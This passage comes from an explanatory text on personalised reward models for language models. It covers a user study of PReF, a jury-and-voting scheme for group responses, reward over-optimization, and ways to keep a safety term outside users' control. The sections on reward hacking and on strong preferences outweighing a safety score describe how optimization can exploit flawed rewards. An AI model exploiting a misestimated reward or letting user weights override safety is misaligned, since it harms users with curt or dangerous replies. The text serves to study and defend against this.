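Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on people. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a focus on science and engineering. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts, with the option of choosing neither:

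1. PReF's selection rule picked the first 15 pairs, and the answers determined the volunteer's weights. The bases came from the Attributes data.
2. For the other 15 prompts, GPT-4o wrote a one-paragraph baseline response.
3. GPT-4o revised the baseline many times, each time according to randomly chosen traits such as "formal" and "concise".
4. PReF selected the revision with the highest reward for that volunteer.
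5. The volunteer compared the selected revision with the baseline, without knowing that the purpose of the questions had changed.

The personalised responses won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is direct evidence that people tend to like what the whole procedure produces, and that bases learned from simulated users can be useful for real users.

The study doesn't show that the personal weights were responsible for PReF's win. Every personalised response was a revision and no baseline response was, so most volunteers may simply have liked the revised style. PReF could also have won by finding one popular style and giving it to everybody. No group received revisions chosen at random, by a shared reward, or with another volunteer's weights. The last comparison would be especially useful because Eldagla and colleagues, using other data, raised doubts about whether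 personal weights improve predictions for real people.

Some volunteers almost always preferred the personalised response, while others were close to indifferent. If the confidence interval treats each person as one observation, its width implies that individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. With 15 comparisons per person, chance alone would produce about 12 points. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven attributes may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about.

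### Choosing one response for a group

Some decisions need a single answer for many people, such as a rule for moderating an online community. Averaging everybody's rewards would give the reward of the average weights, which is a shared reward again. It would also give more influence to people with large weights, whose choices are more consistent. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a vote instead:

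1. Learn shared bases and each annotator's weights with a method such as LoRe, but allow negative weights.
2. For each question, have a language model write varied candidate responses. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. As values change, ask new people some of the original questions, fit their weights over the fixed bases, and add them to the pool of jurors.

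Multiplying a juror's weights by ten doesn't change their ranking, so nobody gains influence by having strong preferences. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response that the fewest jurors rank first. Adding a near-copy of a response doesn't change the outcome under this rule, which helps because language models often write several similar responses.

Freedman's demonstration uses predefined bases, one for each of six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The annotators are simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with weights drawn from distributions that Freedman specified. Most 16th-century annotators value authority and purity and have negative weights on equality, while most 21st-century annotators value care and equality. The fitted rewards ranked pairs of new responses the same way as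 the true rewards 86% to 91% of the time.

Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With mixed juries, they agreed on only one of the three questions:

| Mixed jury's question | Instant runoff and plurality | Borda count and Copeland's method |
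|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | The 16th-century jury's favourite | The 20th-century jury's favourite |
| Marriage | The 16th-century jury's favourite | The 20th-century jury's favourite |
| Witchcraft | The favourite of both the 16th and 20th centuries | The same response |

Plurality counts only each juror's first choice, whereas Borda and Copeland use the full rankings. The 16th-century jurors agreed closely, so they probably ranked the same response first, while the 20th-century jurors split their first choices. The voting rule can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the weights.

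Freedman also proposes keeping only the jurors from the last ω rounds of recruitment and bounds how far such a jury can lag behind the population. If the distribution of tastes moves by at most δ per round, outdated jurors contribute at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the error. With five rounds and δ = 0.02, that is 0.04. A longer window reduces sampling error by including more jurors, but the added jurors' views are older. The bound applies only to distance within the space that the bases span. If a new disagreement falls outside that space, developers have to learn new bases.

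### Optimizing a poorly estimated reward

All these methods search for responses with a high estimated reward, including those whose reward is overestimated. Suppose the system uses a few answers to estimate A's weights and gets (1, −0.5) instead of (1, 0.5). Among the four replies about sleep, it picks the curt one, whose estimated reward is 3.5. A's actual reward is 2.5, slightly less than the 2.75 of the friendly reply. If a larger pool also contains a shorter, much colder reply that scores (4, −4), the system picks that one, which raises the estimated reward to 6 but lowers A's actual reward to 2.

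Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how Gao and colleagues measured it for ordinary reward models by comparing the optimized reward with a separate reference reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains it as a change in distribution, since the comparisons cover ordinary responses while optimization searches among unusual ones that the data barely constrain. For instance, if longer responses were usually better in training, strong optimization can find long responses that aren't better.

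Cai and colleagues warn that the problem can be worse for personal rewards, because they are based on a small and possibly narrow set of feedback. A system may also exaggerate a user's tastes, so that someone who slightly prefers short answers gets only curt ones.

Errors in the weights and errors in the bases call for different remedies. More answers from A would correct A's weights. In the meantime, the system can penalise uncertain rewards. If d is a response's basis scores minus those of an ordinary reply, and H is the Hessian from fitting the weights, the system can choose the response with the highest

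w · d − c √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d),

where c sets the degree of caution. With few answers, this keeps users close to the ordinary reply. It offers no protection against a faulty basis, which affects everyone who puts weight on it. Freedman argues that a diverse jury is harder to exploit than a single reward model, but the jurors share their bases, so a response that exploits one basis may win many votes at once.

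### Keeping safety out of the user's reach

The hand-made safety feature that Barreto and colleagues suggest needs special treatment. If the system fits its weight like any other, a user who keeps choosing dangerous responses will get a low or negative weight on it. Mixed models carry the same risk, since Shi and colleagues' method accepts negative weights, which reverse an objective. The developer can instead fix the weight:

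r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_uk φ_k(x, y) + λ s(x, y),

where s is the safety score and λ is the same for everybody. In a mixture of models, a safety-tuned model can likewise have a fixed exponent.

As with any named feature, developers should also keep the learned bases uncorrelated with s, because the user's weights on them could otherwise offset the safety term. Even then, strong preferences can outweigh the safety term. Suppose the long, warm reply recommends taking sleeping pills with alcohol and has a safety score of −1, while the other replies score 0. With λ = 1, its reward for B falls from 3.0 to 2.0, so B receives the compromise, which has a reward of 2.24. A user with the same tastes but twice the weights, (0.4, 2), still receives the dangerous reply, because its reward is 6 − 1 = 5 and the compromise's is 4.48.

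A threshold avoids this. The system discards every response whose safety score is too low before applying the personal reward to the rest, so no set of weights can bring one back. Cai and colleagues similarly suggest a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs. With guided decoding or mixed models, the system can check the finished response and generate another if it fails. However, the threshold is only as reliable as the safety score. If a user's weights favour a kind of dangerous response that the score misses, a larger pool of responses makes it more likely that one will get through.
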